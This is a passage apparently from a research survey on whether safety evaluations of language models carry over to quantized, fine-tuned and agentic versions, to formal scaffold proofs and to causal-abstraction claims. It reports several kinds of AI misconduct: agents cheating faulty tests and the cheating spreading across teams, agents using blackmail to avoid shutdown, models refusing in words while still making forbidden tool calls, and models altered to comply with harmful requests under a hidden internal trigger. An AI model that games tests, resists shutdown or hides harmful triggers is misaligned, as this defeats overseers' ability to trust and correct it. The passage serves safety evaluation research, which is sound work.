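*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic, and found that quantization did more damage outside English. A paired comparison only in English could therefore miss a change that affects many users.

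### Capability scores and likelihood

Developers usually check that a quantized copy is still good at ordinary tasks, but Kadadekar's results are strong evidence that this doesn't show the copy is still safe. Kadadekar compared measures of text quality with measures of safety across six models. For each of the 36 pairs of measures, the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. In nine of the 51 combinations, quality improved or fell by at most 2 points, while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. In the most extreme case, a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B scored 8.5 points higher than the original for similarity to reference texts, but its refusal rate on harmful requests was 68 points lower.

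Likelihood measures how much probability a copy gives to a sample of text, usually by averaging the negative logarithm of each token's probability. In Kaya's tests, it did not predict the changes in behaviour. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B in the MXFP4 format lost more likelihood than any of the model's other working copies, but its forced-start behaviour barely changed. With half the real rounding error, Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.005 nats per token, which is probably too little for a routine check to detect, yet its rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points.

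Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, give partial evidence on the other side. They rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits and measured safety with multiple-choice questions. Among the existing methods they tried on Llama-3.1-8B, those that predicted text better generally also scored higher on safety. But their own method scored 2.6 points higher on safety than the best existing method, despite predicting text slightly worse. The general pattern is unsurprising, because multiple-choice questions test what a model knows about safety more than whether it refuses.

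A sharp fall in capability is a good reason to reject a copy. In Kadadekar's data, quality and refusals collapsed together in the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B. But a copy that scores well on capability still needs a separate safety test.

Simple measurements inside the network have not so far replaced the behavioural test. Kaya and Kadadekar both examined a direction in the activations that other researchers had linked to refusal. In Kadadekar's copies, the direction hardly changed even when refusals collapsed. In Kaya's, activations moved along it by similar amounts whether or not a copy's behaviour changed. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) propose comparing builds by how well their activations separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones before the reply begins. They point out that a model can give a harmful answer even when its activations distinguish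 the prompt as dangerous, so this measurement would supplement a behavioural test rather than replace it.

### Fine-tuning after the evaluation

Customers often fine-tune a model after the developer has tested it. They do this to change the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to presume that the earlier safety results still hold.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares models trained on new data with models trained on their own answers, to separate the effect of new content from the effect of the training process. Training on their own answers improved safety at first and lowered it only slightly after more training, while the new data lowered it much further. The content therefore seems to matter more than the training process. The paper also repeats each training run with five random seeds and finds that fine-tuning makes the results of safety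 evaluations less consistent. A customer who tests one fine-tuned model therefore can't assume that a second model trained on the same data will be equally safe.

A fine-tuned model needs a new safety evaluation, including the check for whether it behaves differently in tests. A paired comparison with the original can show what changed on the chosen prompts, but the training may have introduced behaviour that those prompts don't cover. If the customer then quantizes the fine-tuned model, the 4-bit copy should be compared with the fine-tuned model at full precision, because comparing it with the vendor's original would mix the effects of training and rounding.

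## Carrying the claim from the model to the agent built on it

Suppose the vendor has tested the exact 4-bit copy that the company runs, and the copy refused 99% of harmful requests in a chat window. The company then lets this copy open files and send messages. The weights are the same, but the vendor measured only the model's written replies, so the company still needs to know how the assistant acts when it can use these tools.

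### Why an agent does not refine its model

Each time an agent's scaffold calls the model, it sends text and receives text, and that exchange is a trace of the model. A rule that held for every possible exchange would therefore hold for each of the agent's calls. But a language model can produce practically any text, so instead of such rules developers have rates of how often the model behaves safely, and these depend on where the inputs come from. An agent's inputs include tool results, documents and its own earlier output, which rarely appear in a chat test.

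The scaffold also calls the network repeatedly. If each call has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule, regardless of what happened in earlier calls, the chance of at least one violation in a 50-call session is 4.9%.

Memory causes a different problem. Suppose the assistant opens the price list on Monday and saves a summary in notes it keeps between sessions. On Tuesday the scaffold puts those notes into the prompt, and the assistant messages a supplier. Neither session breaks NRW, because a trace covers only one session, but the prices may have left the company. To catch this, the company would have to count loading the notes as a file read, or define a trace to cover every session that shares them.

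A bare model produces only text, so the company also has to restate the vendor's claim as a claim about actions. "The model refuses harmful requests" becomes "the assistant takes no action that carries out any part of a harmful request".

A model can refuse a harmful request in its final message and still make a forbidden tool call in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, ran six leading models as agents in simulated workplaces, such as a pharmaceutical company and a law office. They checked each run's final message for a refusal, and separately compared its tool calls with a list of forbidden ones. In one example, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols, but also called the tools that retrieve clinical data and export a document. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, 219 runs out of about 4,500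 harmful requests combined a refusal in words with a forbidden call. Such runs were uncommon, but they occurred with all six models, and a test based only on final messages would have counted them as safe.

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, give an example of a restated claim. Their "operational envelope" lists the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, and rules that every state and action must obey. An agent that looks for money laundering, for example, may flag a suspicious transaction but not approve a loan. A trace complies if every step does, so the claim is a safety property. They support such claims with simulated scenarios rather than proofs, and their best set of scenarios covered only 48.3% of the regulatory requirements they collected.

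### How agents differ from the models inside them

Many safety tests describe a situation to a model in a few sentences and ask what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that the answers are poor evidence about agents built on the same model, because these agents differ from the model in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing.

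To illustrate the difference in inputs, they imagine a questionnaire that tells a model its developer will replace it tomorrow, points out that it could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. An agent in that position would see a workspace with messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy, a folder of deployment files and a cheerful email that mentions the update. It would have to notice that the email mattered and think of copying itself without anyone suggesting it. Models often change their answers when testers change details of a prompt that don't affect its meaning, so a difference this large could easily change what a model does.

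The outputs differ because a questionnaire usually offers a few options, while an agent that controls a mouse and keyboard can in principle do anything a remote worker can. Tools also change what a model can do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment by Schick and colleagues in which a model with tools correctly answered 27.3% of a set of questions about time. A similar model without tools answered 3.9% correctly, and a larger one 0.8%.

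A questionnaire also ends after one answer, while an agent acts, sees the result and acts again. This lets the agent adapt, but also lets problems build up. For example, models make more mistakes when their earlier responses contain errors, and a series of individually harmless actions can together cause harm.

Finally, scaffolds change how a model processes a task by prompting it to plan, storing its notes or splitting the task into parts. Yao and colleagues found that a simple scaffold raised the success rate on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. When Jiang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview a scaffold for machine-learning competitions, the share of its solutions that beat the median human competitor rose from 13.6% to 59.1%.

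These numbers measure ability, but a model's willingness to cause harm might still carry over unchanged to the agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite more direct evidence. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard training from human feedback to a misaligned model, which then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Lynch and colleagues found that agents built on models from all the leading developers resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases to avoid being shut down. That result shows that harmless requests can lead to harmful actions, but not what a chat test of the same models would have predicted. Gringras, by contrast, found that two of three scaffolds barely changed scores on safety questions, though those tests scored answers, not actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary.

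### The same network with and without tools

The same network produces both the chat answers and the agent's actions. If training has taught it to recognise and avoid harm, we might expect it to do so in both settings. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same request with and without tools.

An early benchmark, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), provides 110 harmful tasks that each require several tools, with simulated versions of those tools. When the researchers asked for each task without trying to defeat the model's safeguards, Llama-3.1-405B refused 88.3% of them, GPT-4o mini refused 22%, and Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1%. These models are old, but the tasks are still useful.

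In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave AgentHarm's requests to eight open-weight models under several conditions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused for four of them.

| Model | Chat | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
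| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 85.0 | 78.0 |

Across all eight, refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points from the first condition to the last. A system prompt that encouraged tool use had little effect when no tools were present. Some of the drop may come from a change in scoring. Rodríguez and colleagues used a language model to judge the chat answers but looked for specific tool calls once tools were available. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could, so models that reason before acting may behave differently.

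They then examined the networks' activations. A direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat also separated them when tools were present, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91. But at the same score along this kind of direction, the models were less likely to refuse with tools than in chat. The reply is right that recognition of harmful requests carries over, at least in these models, but refusal also depends on other factors.

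Some refusal behaviour does transfer. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matched requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, and counted how often a request that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. This happened 22.9% of the time for Llama-3.1-70B and 51.9% for Qwen3-14B. From the paper's overall rates, we calculate that requests the models had not refused in chat led to unsafe calls about 48% of the time for Llama and about 62% for Qwen. A refusal in chat therefore roughly halved the risk for Llama, but for Qwen it was only weak evidence that the agent would behave safely.

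Command R 7B had the lowest rate, 9.8%, but it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools for only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so its low rate is partly due to calling tools less often in general.

Safety training on text can also carry over to tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) fine-tuned small models on 80 harmful requests paired with plain-text refusals. In some models, this reduced harmful tool calls without reducing benign ones. In Llama-3.2-3B it reduced both, and the rate of benign calls fell to 80.7%. The experiment used only one random seed, so it is weak evidence about how often such training carries over.

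Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest using model organisms to show that a chat test is valid for agents. A tester would check whether the test distinguishes agents known to have some dangerous tendency from agents known not to have it, across a range of scaffolds and situations. A simpler check is whether models that do better in chat also do better as agents. In Rodríguez and colleagues' data, they often don't. For example, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but with tools they refused 9.6% and 78.0% respectively. Without better evidence that chat results carry over to agents, the vendor has to test the assistant in the scaffold the company uses and score its actions.

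### Agents that see each other's work

Testing one agent in its scaffold may still not show how several copies behave together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents, who were given programming problems that each included one wrong test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the problem. A cheating agent wrote code that passed the faulty test, typically by returning the answer the test required.

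When agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of submissions, where an automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw only honest work in the record, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

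Two explanations seem plausible, and the data give some support to both. The "accepted" label may act as permission. 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions said that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't told this. The record also shows agents how to pass a test that they can't pass honestly. Showing lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record still cheated.

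Computer scientists often reason about combined systems by giving each component an assumption and a guarantee. The component keeps its guarantee as long as its inputs meet the assumption, and the other components have to ensure that they do. Here, the single-agent result supports the guarantee "seldom cheats" under the assumption "sees no accepted cheat". But agents that seldom cheat can't ensure that their teammates never see an accepted cheat. If 16 agents each have an independent 4% chance of cheating in a round, the chance that at least one does is 48%, and once one does, the assumption no longer holds for its teammates.

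Cheating spread less in other conditions. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and removed the "accepted" labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated stayed at 12%. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

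It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time. The zero-failure bound gives an upper limit of 3.5% on its rate of cheating in those conditions. A team needs this kind of single-agent result because it tests the agent when a teammate has already misbehaved.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't estimate how often cheating spreads in ordinary use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real case in which agents picked up exploits from a message board. The foundation warns that it is unclear how strongly the cheating spread, because agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

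### Treating the model as an arbitrary source of actions

All these results concern how likely a model is to do something. A proof about the scaffold can avoid that question by assuming the model might do anything. Moon and Varshney develop this approach, which they call containment verification, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

They represent the model as a procedure with no body that returns a value of type "action". This type is a fixed list of possible actions and their arguments, such as "read this path" or "call this tool". Dafny has no code to examine, so it has to allow for every value of the type. The proof therefore covers every sequence of actions on the list, including any that a malicious model or a random number generator would produce.

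The specification M and the implementation I each start in some state. At each step, the model supplies an action a, and the system moves from state s to state s′ and emits a boundary event e. An event might be a message leaving the machine, or "none" if the scaffold refuses the action. Each system must have at least one possible step for every state and action. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) defines which steps are acceptable, with Π_M for the specification and Π_I for the implementation.

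I refines M if someone can define which states are partners and which events match, so that three conditions hold:

1. The start states of M and I are partners.
2. If s_M and s_I are partners, and I can step from s_I to s_I′ with action a and event e_I, then M can step from s_M to some partner of s_I′ with the same action and a matching event e_M.
3. For every pair of steps matched in this way, if M's step satisfies Π_M, then I's step satisfies Π_I.

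The first two conditions require a forward simulation that also matches events. The third carries the policy from one set of events to the other.

By the soundness theorem, if I refines M and every step that M can take satisfies Π_M, for every sequence of actions, then every step of I satisfies Π_I, regardless of what chooses the actions.

To prove it, take any run of I, with actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The start states are partners by the first condition. Suppose the two systems are in partner states after i steps. M can then also take action aᵢ and reach a partner of I's next state, by the second condition. By induction, M has a run with the same actions as I's run. Every step of M's run satisfies Π_M, because the first premise covers every sequence of actions. Every step of I's run therefore satisfies Π_I, by the third condition.

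The proof therefore still applies if the company quantizes the model, fine-tunes it or replaces it with a more capable one.

### The proof for the example assistant

Suppose the assistant's possible actions are opening a file, sending a message and replying to the user. The specification needs to record only whether the assistant has opened a file in this session.

| Action | File opened before? | Event | File opened after? |
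|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file | Yes or no | File read | Yes |
| Send a message | No | Network write | No |
| Send a message | Yes | None | Yes |
| Reply to the user | Yes or no | None | Unchanged |

Under the policy Π_M, a network write can happen only from "no", a file read always leads to "yes", and "yes" never changes back to "no". Every row of the table satisfies all three conditions, so the theorem's first premise holds.

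The policy concerns single steps, but it implies NRW. After a file read the state is "yes", and it stays "yes" for the rest of the session, so no network write can follow. All three parts are necessary. With only the first, a scaffold that never recorded its file reads would satisfy the policy and could still break NRW.

The real scaffold stores more than one bit. Suppose it keeps the conversation, its settings and a list of opened files. States in which the list is empty are partners of "no", and all other states are partners of "yes". The list starts empty, so the first condition holds.

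For the second condition, an engineer checks each branch of the code. Suppose the code reads a file before adding it to the list, and an error in between can leave the list empty. The file read would then end in a state partnered with "no". The table has no such step, so the proof would fail. The engineer can fix this by adding the file to the list before reading it.

Π_I requires the same three things of the real scaffold, including that no request reaches the messaging service once the list contains a file. The third condition guards against a bad choice of matching events. If a real request to the messaging service could match the event "none", the second condition could hold for a scaffold with no gate, because a forbidden message that the scaffold sent would match one that the specification refused. The third condition would fail, since the specification's step satisfies its policy and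 the scaffold's step does not.

The company would have to extend this proof if it ran several assistants together. Suppose each assistant has its own gate and list. One opens the price list and passes the contents to another, which has opened nothing and can still send messages. Both gates work as proved, and NRW holds for each assistant, but it fails for the pair. The gates would need to share one list or treat a message from another assistant as a file read.

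### The PocketFlow verification

Moon and Varshney applied their method to PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines. Its interface has four types of action. The policy allows an agent to read files only inside a set workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps.

Language models wrote the specification, the model of the framework and the proof, and Dafny checked the result. Moon and Varshney hid the code from the language model that wrote the safety rules so that the specification would not merely redescribe the code. They ran the process with and without this restriction on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every proof in all four runs, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the agent. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

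Dafny can accept a proof of a worthless specification, so each specification also had to pass three checks. The file had to be well formed, and the proof had to fail both when the pipeline stripped out most of its content and when a language model introduced a plausible error. One specification passed all three even though one of its safety rules was vacuous, meaning true only because it applied to nothing.

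The document-retrieval agent may read only documents on an approved list, but the template for the safety rules had no place for documents, only a list of tool calls and a list of approved tools. When the language model could see the code, it treated documents as separate from tool calls and left the list of tool calls empty throughout. The rule "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no tool calls to check, so the specification didn't restrict which documents the agent read. When the language model couldn't see the code, it recorded each document as a tool call, so the rule did restrict the agent.

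The checks missed this because they altered parts of the proof that other claims also relied on. The altered proofs failed, as they should, but their failure didn't show that every safety rule applied to something. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to something in some state the system can reach.

The company can do this for NRW with little effort. It should find one run of the specification that contains a file read and another that contains a network write. It should also have the real assistant send a message before it opens any file, and confirm that the translated log contains a network write, because if the translation never produces one, NRW holds for any assistant.

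### What lies outside the proof

The theorem is about events in the model of the scaffold. To apply it to the real assistant, the company must also establish what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which means that everything the assistant can do to the outside world must pass through the verified interface and appear as one of the modelled events. Their model leaves out timing, hardware faults and actions that run at the same time. If the scaffold carried out two actions at once, for example, it might approve a message just before it recorded a file read, and send the message just after. Moon and Varshney recommend running the agent in a sandbox as well, to limit what the whole process can reach if the interface has a gap.

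The guarantee also depends on how narrow the actions are. If the company adds an action that runs any command in a shell, the text interface to the operating system, a single command can read a file and then send its contents elsewhere. If the policy classifies commands as harmless, the proof no longer establishes NRW. If it classifies each one as a possible file read followed by a network write, the gate has to block them all. The company could instead run commands in a sandbox without network access and count each command as a file read, but NRW would then also depend on the sandbox.

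A scaffold still cannot guarantee claims about the meaning of text, such as that a message is truthful. Vaid's experiments show this limit. A scaffold could prevent an agent from changing the test file, since that is a write to a known path, but it could not tell from the action alone whether the submitted code solves the problem or just returns the answer that the faulty test expects.

A gate that blocks forbidden calls doesn't necessarily make the model better behaved. Cartagena and Teixeira found no detectable difference in how often models attempted such calls with and without software blocking them. The company should therefore record blocked actions as well as completed ones, because they are evidence of how the model may behave where the gate doesn't apply.

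### Proofs that assume each step works

Some methods instead assume that the model works as intended. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof language Lean to check an agent's workflow, a plan that divides a task into steps. The first of its three layers checks the workflow's structure, for instance that no step uses an unset variable. The second gives each step a precondition and a postcondition, and checks that earlier steps establish what later steps need. The third examines records of actual runs to find the step that went wrong, using Lean, ordinary programs and a language model as a judge.

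The second layer assumes that if a step's precondition holds, the model can carry out the step so that its postcondition holds. This assumption is called LLMExec. Moon and Varshney don't need it, but they can prove only claims about actions at the boundary. Lean4Agent can check whether the steps of a plan fit together, but its conclusion fails if the model doesn't do what a step requires. If a model meets each postcondition 99% of the time, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, it completes a 20-step workflow without a failure only 82% of the time.

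Wang, Huang and colleagues compared workflows that passed their checks with those that failed, using five models on difficult software problems and questions about AI papers. The workflows that passed scored 11.94% higher on average. This suggests that the checks find real mistakes in plans, though the benchmarks measured task success, not safety.

The two methods could support different parts of one argument. For example, the company might want the assistant to leave confidential prices out of a summary it sends to a customer. A proof about the scaffold could show that every message passes through a step where the model is meant to remove those prices before the message is sent. Only tests can show how often the model performs that step correctly.

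### The cost of proofs about software

Proofs about software have usually taken a lot of work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years. Few companies would put that much work into verifying the scaffold of an office assistant.

Language models have made this much easier. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. The properties are narrower than overall security. For a library for RISC-V chips, for instance, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

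PocketFlow is far smaller than most frameworks that companies use, and a framework with dozens of types of action would need many more cases. Moon and Varshney leave larger frameworks to future work. The results for the 123 libraries suggest that writing the proofs need not be the main obstacle. A proof checker applies the same standard to every proof, so the company doesn't have to trust the language model that wrote it. The company's engineers still have to read the policy and the matching of events, make sure that no rule is vacuous, and confirm that the assistant has no other route to the messaging service.

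## Checking claims about the network's internal workings

If two networks give the same probabilities for every possible text, they share every property that depends only on inputs and outputs. No user could tell which one was running, and the two are bisimilar if a state is just the text so far. Someone who had checked every input would learn nothing more about behaviour from a claim about the mechanism. But nobody can check every input to a language model, so a claim about the mechanism can support predictions about untested inputs, and can help to predict what happens when someone fine-tunes or edits the network. Some claims are also about the internals themselves, such as the claim that a model never considers deceiving its evaluators.

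In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that we almost never want to understand just one fixed system on a fixed list of inputs. We see a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know how it will handle new cases or respond to further training.

### Two circuits that compute the same function

Suppose a circuit receives two pairs of digits and must output "yes" if the digits match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. The correct output is "yes" for 3, 3, 8, 8 and for 3, 5, 8, 1, but "no" for 3, 3, 8, 1. The two circuits below, adapted from Geiger, Harding and Icard, both give the right answer every time.

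| Circuit | First hidden variable | Second hidden variable | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing | Do the first two digits match? | Do the last two digits match? | Yes if the hidden variables agree |
| Copying | Do the first two digits match? | Are the two pairs alike? | Same as the second hidden variable |

Given 3, 3, 8, 8, both circuits answer yes. If an engineer changes the first hidden variable from yes to no and leaves the second unchanged, the comparing circuit's answer becomes no because its hidden variables now disagree. The copying circuit still answers yes because its output doesn't depend on the first hidden variable.

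The difference matters to anyone who wants to modify a network. A developer might find a variable that records whether a request is harmful and strengthen it to make the model refuse more often. This fails if the network resembles the copying circuit.

The copying circuit also shows the main weakness of probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A probe on the circuit's first hidden variable would always correctly predict whether the first two digits match, even though the circuit never uses that variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard set three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something: it carries the information, the system uses that information for the task, and it could be wrong. A probe tests only the first. To test the second, someone has to change the variable and see whether the system's output changes.

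### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction, the counterpart of refinement for claims about mechanisms, relates a network to a simple algorithm that someone thinks the network carries out. In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave the definitions that most later work builds on. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to variables spread over many neurons.

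Let L be the network and H the algorithm. A map τ translates the values of all the network's neurons into values of the algorithm's variables. A second map ω translates each intervention on the network, such as fixing certain neurons at certain values, into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if

τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i))

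for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same values as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that.

A refinement mapping has to match only the steps a system takes in normal operation. The two circuits refine each other, since their inputs and outputs always agree. Causal abstraction can distinguish them because it also requires the match to hold when the hidden variables are changed.

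*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions is not enough to locate each of the algorithm's variables in the network. A constructive abstraction locates them by assigning each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups, and ignoring any neurons left over.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs called the base and the source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activations that supposedly hold some variable. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replacing the same activations with the recorded ones. If the hypothesis is right, the output matches what the algorithm gives after the same swap.

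### A numerical example

The following network is a version of one in both papers by Geiger and co-authors. From the digits x1 to x4, its first layer computes

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1),

h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3).

Let p = h1 + h2, which is the gap between the first two digits, and q = h3 + h4, the gap between the last two. The remaining layers compute

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

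The network answers yes if y = 0 and no if y is positive. If both gaps are zero, y is zero. If only one gap is zero, y is 0.01 times the other gap. If neither is zero, the subtracted term is larger whatever the digits are, so y is again zero.

The hypothesis is that this network carries out the comparing circuit's algorithm, with h1 and h2 together holding the first hidden variable (yes if h1 = h2) and h3 and h4 holding the second. The table shows one interchange intervention.

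| Run | Digits | h1, h2, h3, h4 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4, 4, 7, 2 | 0, 0, 5, 0 | 0.05 | No |
| Source | 5, 1, 6, 6 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.04 | No |
| Base, with h1 and h2 from the source | 4, 4, 7, 2 | 4, 0, 5, 0 | 0 | Yes |

After the swap, the comparing circuit would have "no" for both hidden variables and answer yes, as the network does. The copying circuit would still answer no, so this test rules it out as a description of these neurons. The test can also show that a hidden variable has been assigned to the wrong neurons. If someone thought that h1 and h3 held the first hidden variable and swapped those instead, the activations would be 4, 0, 0, 0 and the network would still answer no, contrary to the prediction.

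Four digits allow only 10,000 inputs, so a computer could check every pair of base and source. With a language model, researchers sample pairs and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's. This share is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues generalise it to a graded notion of abstraction, which requires a measure of distance, a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic such as the mean. Like a refusal rate, the score therefore depends on the chosen distribution and can hide rare failures. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also describe behavioural evaluation as the special case in which the algorithm has only two variables, an input and an output.

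Even a perfect score applies only to the kind of inputs used in the tests. The example network passes every interchange test on digits. But given the numbers 200, 0, 1, 0, it computes y = 199 − 198.99 = 0.01 and answers no, although neither pair matches and the right answer is yes. The formula shows that this happens exactly when both gaps are positive and one is more than 199 times the other. Someone who understands a network's computation this completely doesn't need the interchange tests, but nobody yet understands a large language model this well.

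### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own group of neurons. When Geiger and others trained a network on a version of the matching task, they could not find the comparing algorithm in any groups of neurons, but they found it after rotating the space of activations so that each coordinate was a mixture of neurons. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains the rotation until interchange interventions give the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

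Researchers who can choose new coordinates must decide how complicated the translation can be. If any translation is allowed, even the two circuits become equivalent. An engineer can replace the copying circuit's second hidden variable with one that records whether the two original hidden variables agree. The new variable is true exactly when the last two digits match, so the copying circuit now has the comparing circuit's variables. Imitating a change to the comparing circuit's first variable requires changing what both of the copying circuit's original hidden variables compute, but the definition permits this.

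Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. If the map can be any one-to-one function and the interventions use only values that arise from real inputs, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of a network that does the task correctly. Their proof also requires that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that each layer has some activations that lead to any given output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

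Roughly, this works because the activations identify the input. The map can use them to recover the input, compute the algorithm's variables, and then find activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. Because the map performs this computation itself, the test provides almost no information about the network.

Their experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. In one task, a text mentions two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the model should continue with "Juana". With flexible non-linear maps, they achieved nearly perfect interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On a small network for the matching task, also with random weights, the most flexible map exceeded 80%.

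### Restricting the map

An obvious response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the same experiments, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress in learning the task much more closely, and became nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained. But this restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite evidence that some don't, and conclude that there is no principled way to trade off a map's simplicity against its accuracy.

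Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can find in it. They point out that even a strange map gives real control over the network's output. But they don't think that showing a network implements an algorithm in this sense always explains something. They think a useful claim has to predict behaviour on inputs that weren't used to find the map. They cite a study in which Huang and colleagues used linear maps to find variables that helped predict how a model would respond to variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

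The theorem guarantees nothing about new inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. But their maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so a test set that closely resembles the training set is not enough. A researcher can also run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the search works equally well there, the original result was probably due to the map.

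Linear maps can also make a model appear to use information that it ignores. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. Nothing in the network reads this neuron, so the model's behaviour is unchanged. A separate direction in the model's activations determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the neuron and this direction into one coordinate. Copying that coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then makes the model prefer "are" to "is", as if it used gender to choose the form of the verb.

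They then found such a false feature in Pythia-1B, an open language model with no added neuron. They also prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output, even if the network never connects the two directions. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

A plausible hypothesis can fail in the same way as the implausible one that English verbs agree with gender. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. A published benchmark suggests that language models might do the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a coordinate that behaves like this carried digit. Swapping it between sums changes the answer by ten, as predicted. But when they deleted the two-dimensional part of the activations that contained the coordinate, the model still added correctly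 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need the feature to add, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

The same mistake could affect a safety claim. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model's recognition of tests influences its actions. One direction in the model's activations might separate test prompts from real ones, and another might control whether the model refuses. A flexible enough search could combine them and lead the developer to infer an influence that doesn't exist. The developer should therefore also delete the supposed variable during ordinary runs and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

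### Models that pass the tests but yield to a small change

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, used interventions to find out how small an internal change is enough to make a model that refuses harmful requests comply with them. They define the "audit gap" as the difference between the safety that tests without interventions can certify and the weakness that interventions reveal.

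To show that such a gap can exist, they altered three small open models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They trained each altered model to behave like the original in ordinary use, but to comply with harmful requests when someone makes a particular small change to the activations in one middle layer. They call these models "dissociated".

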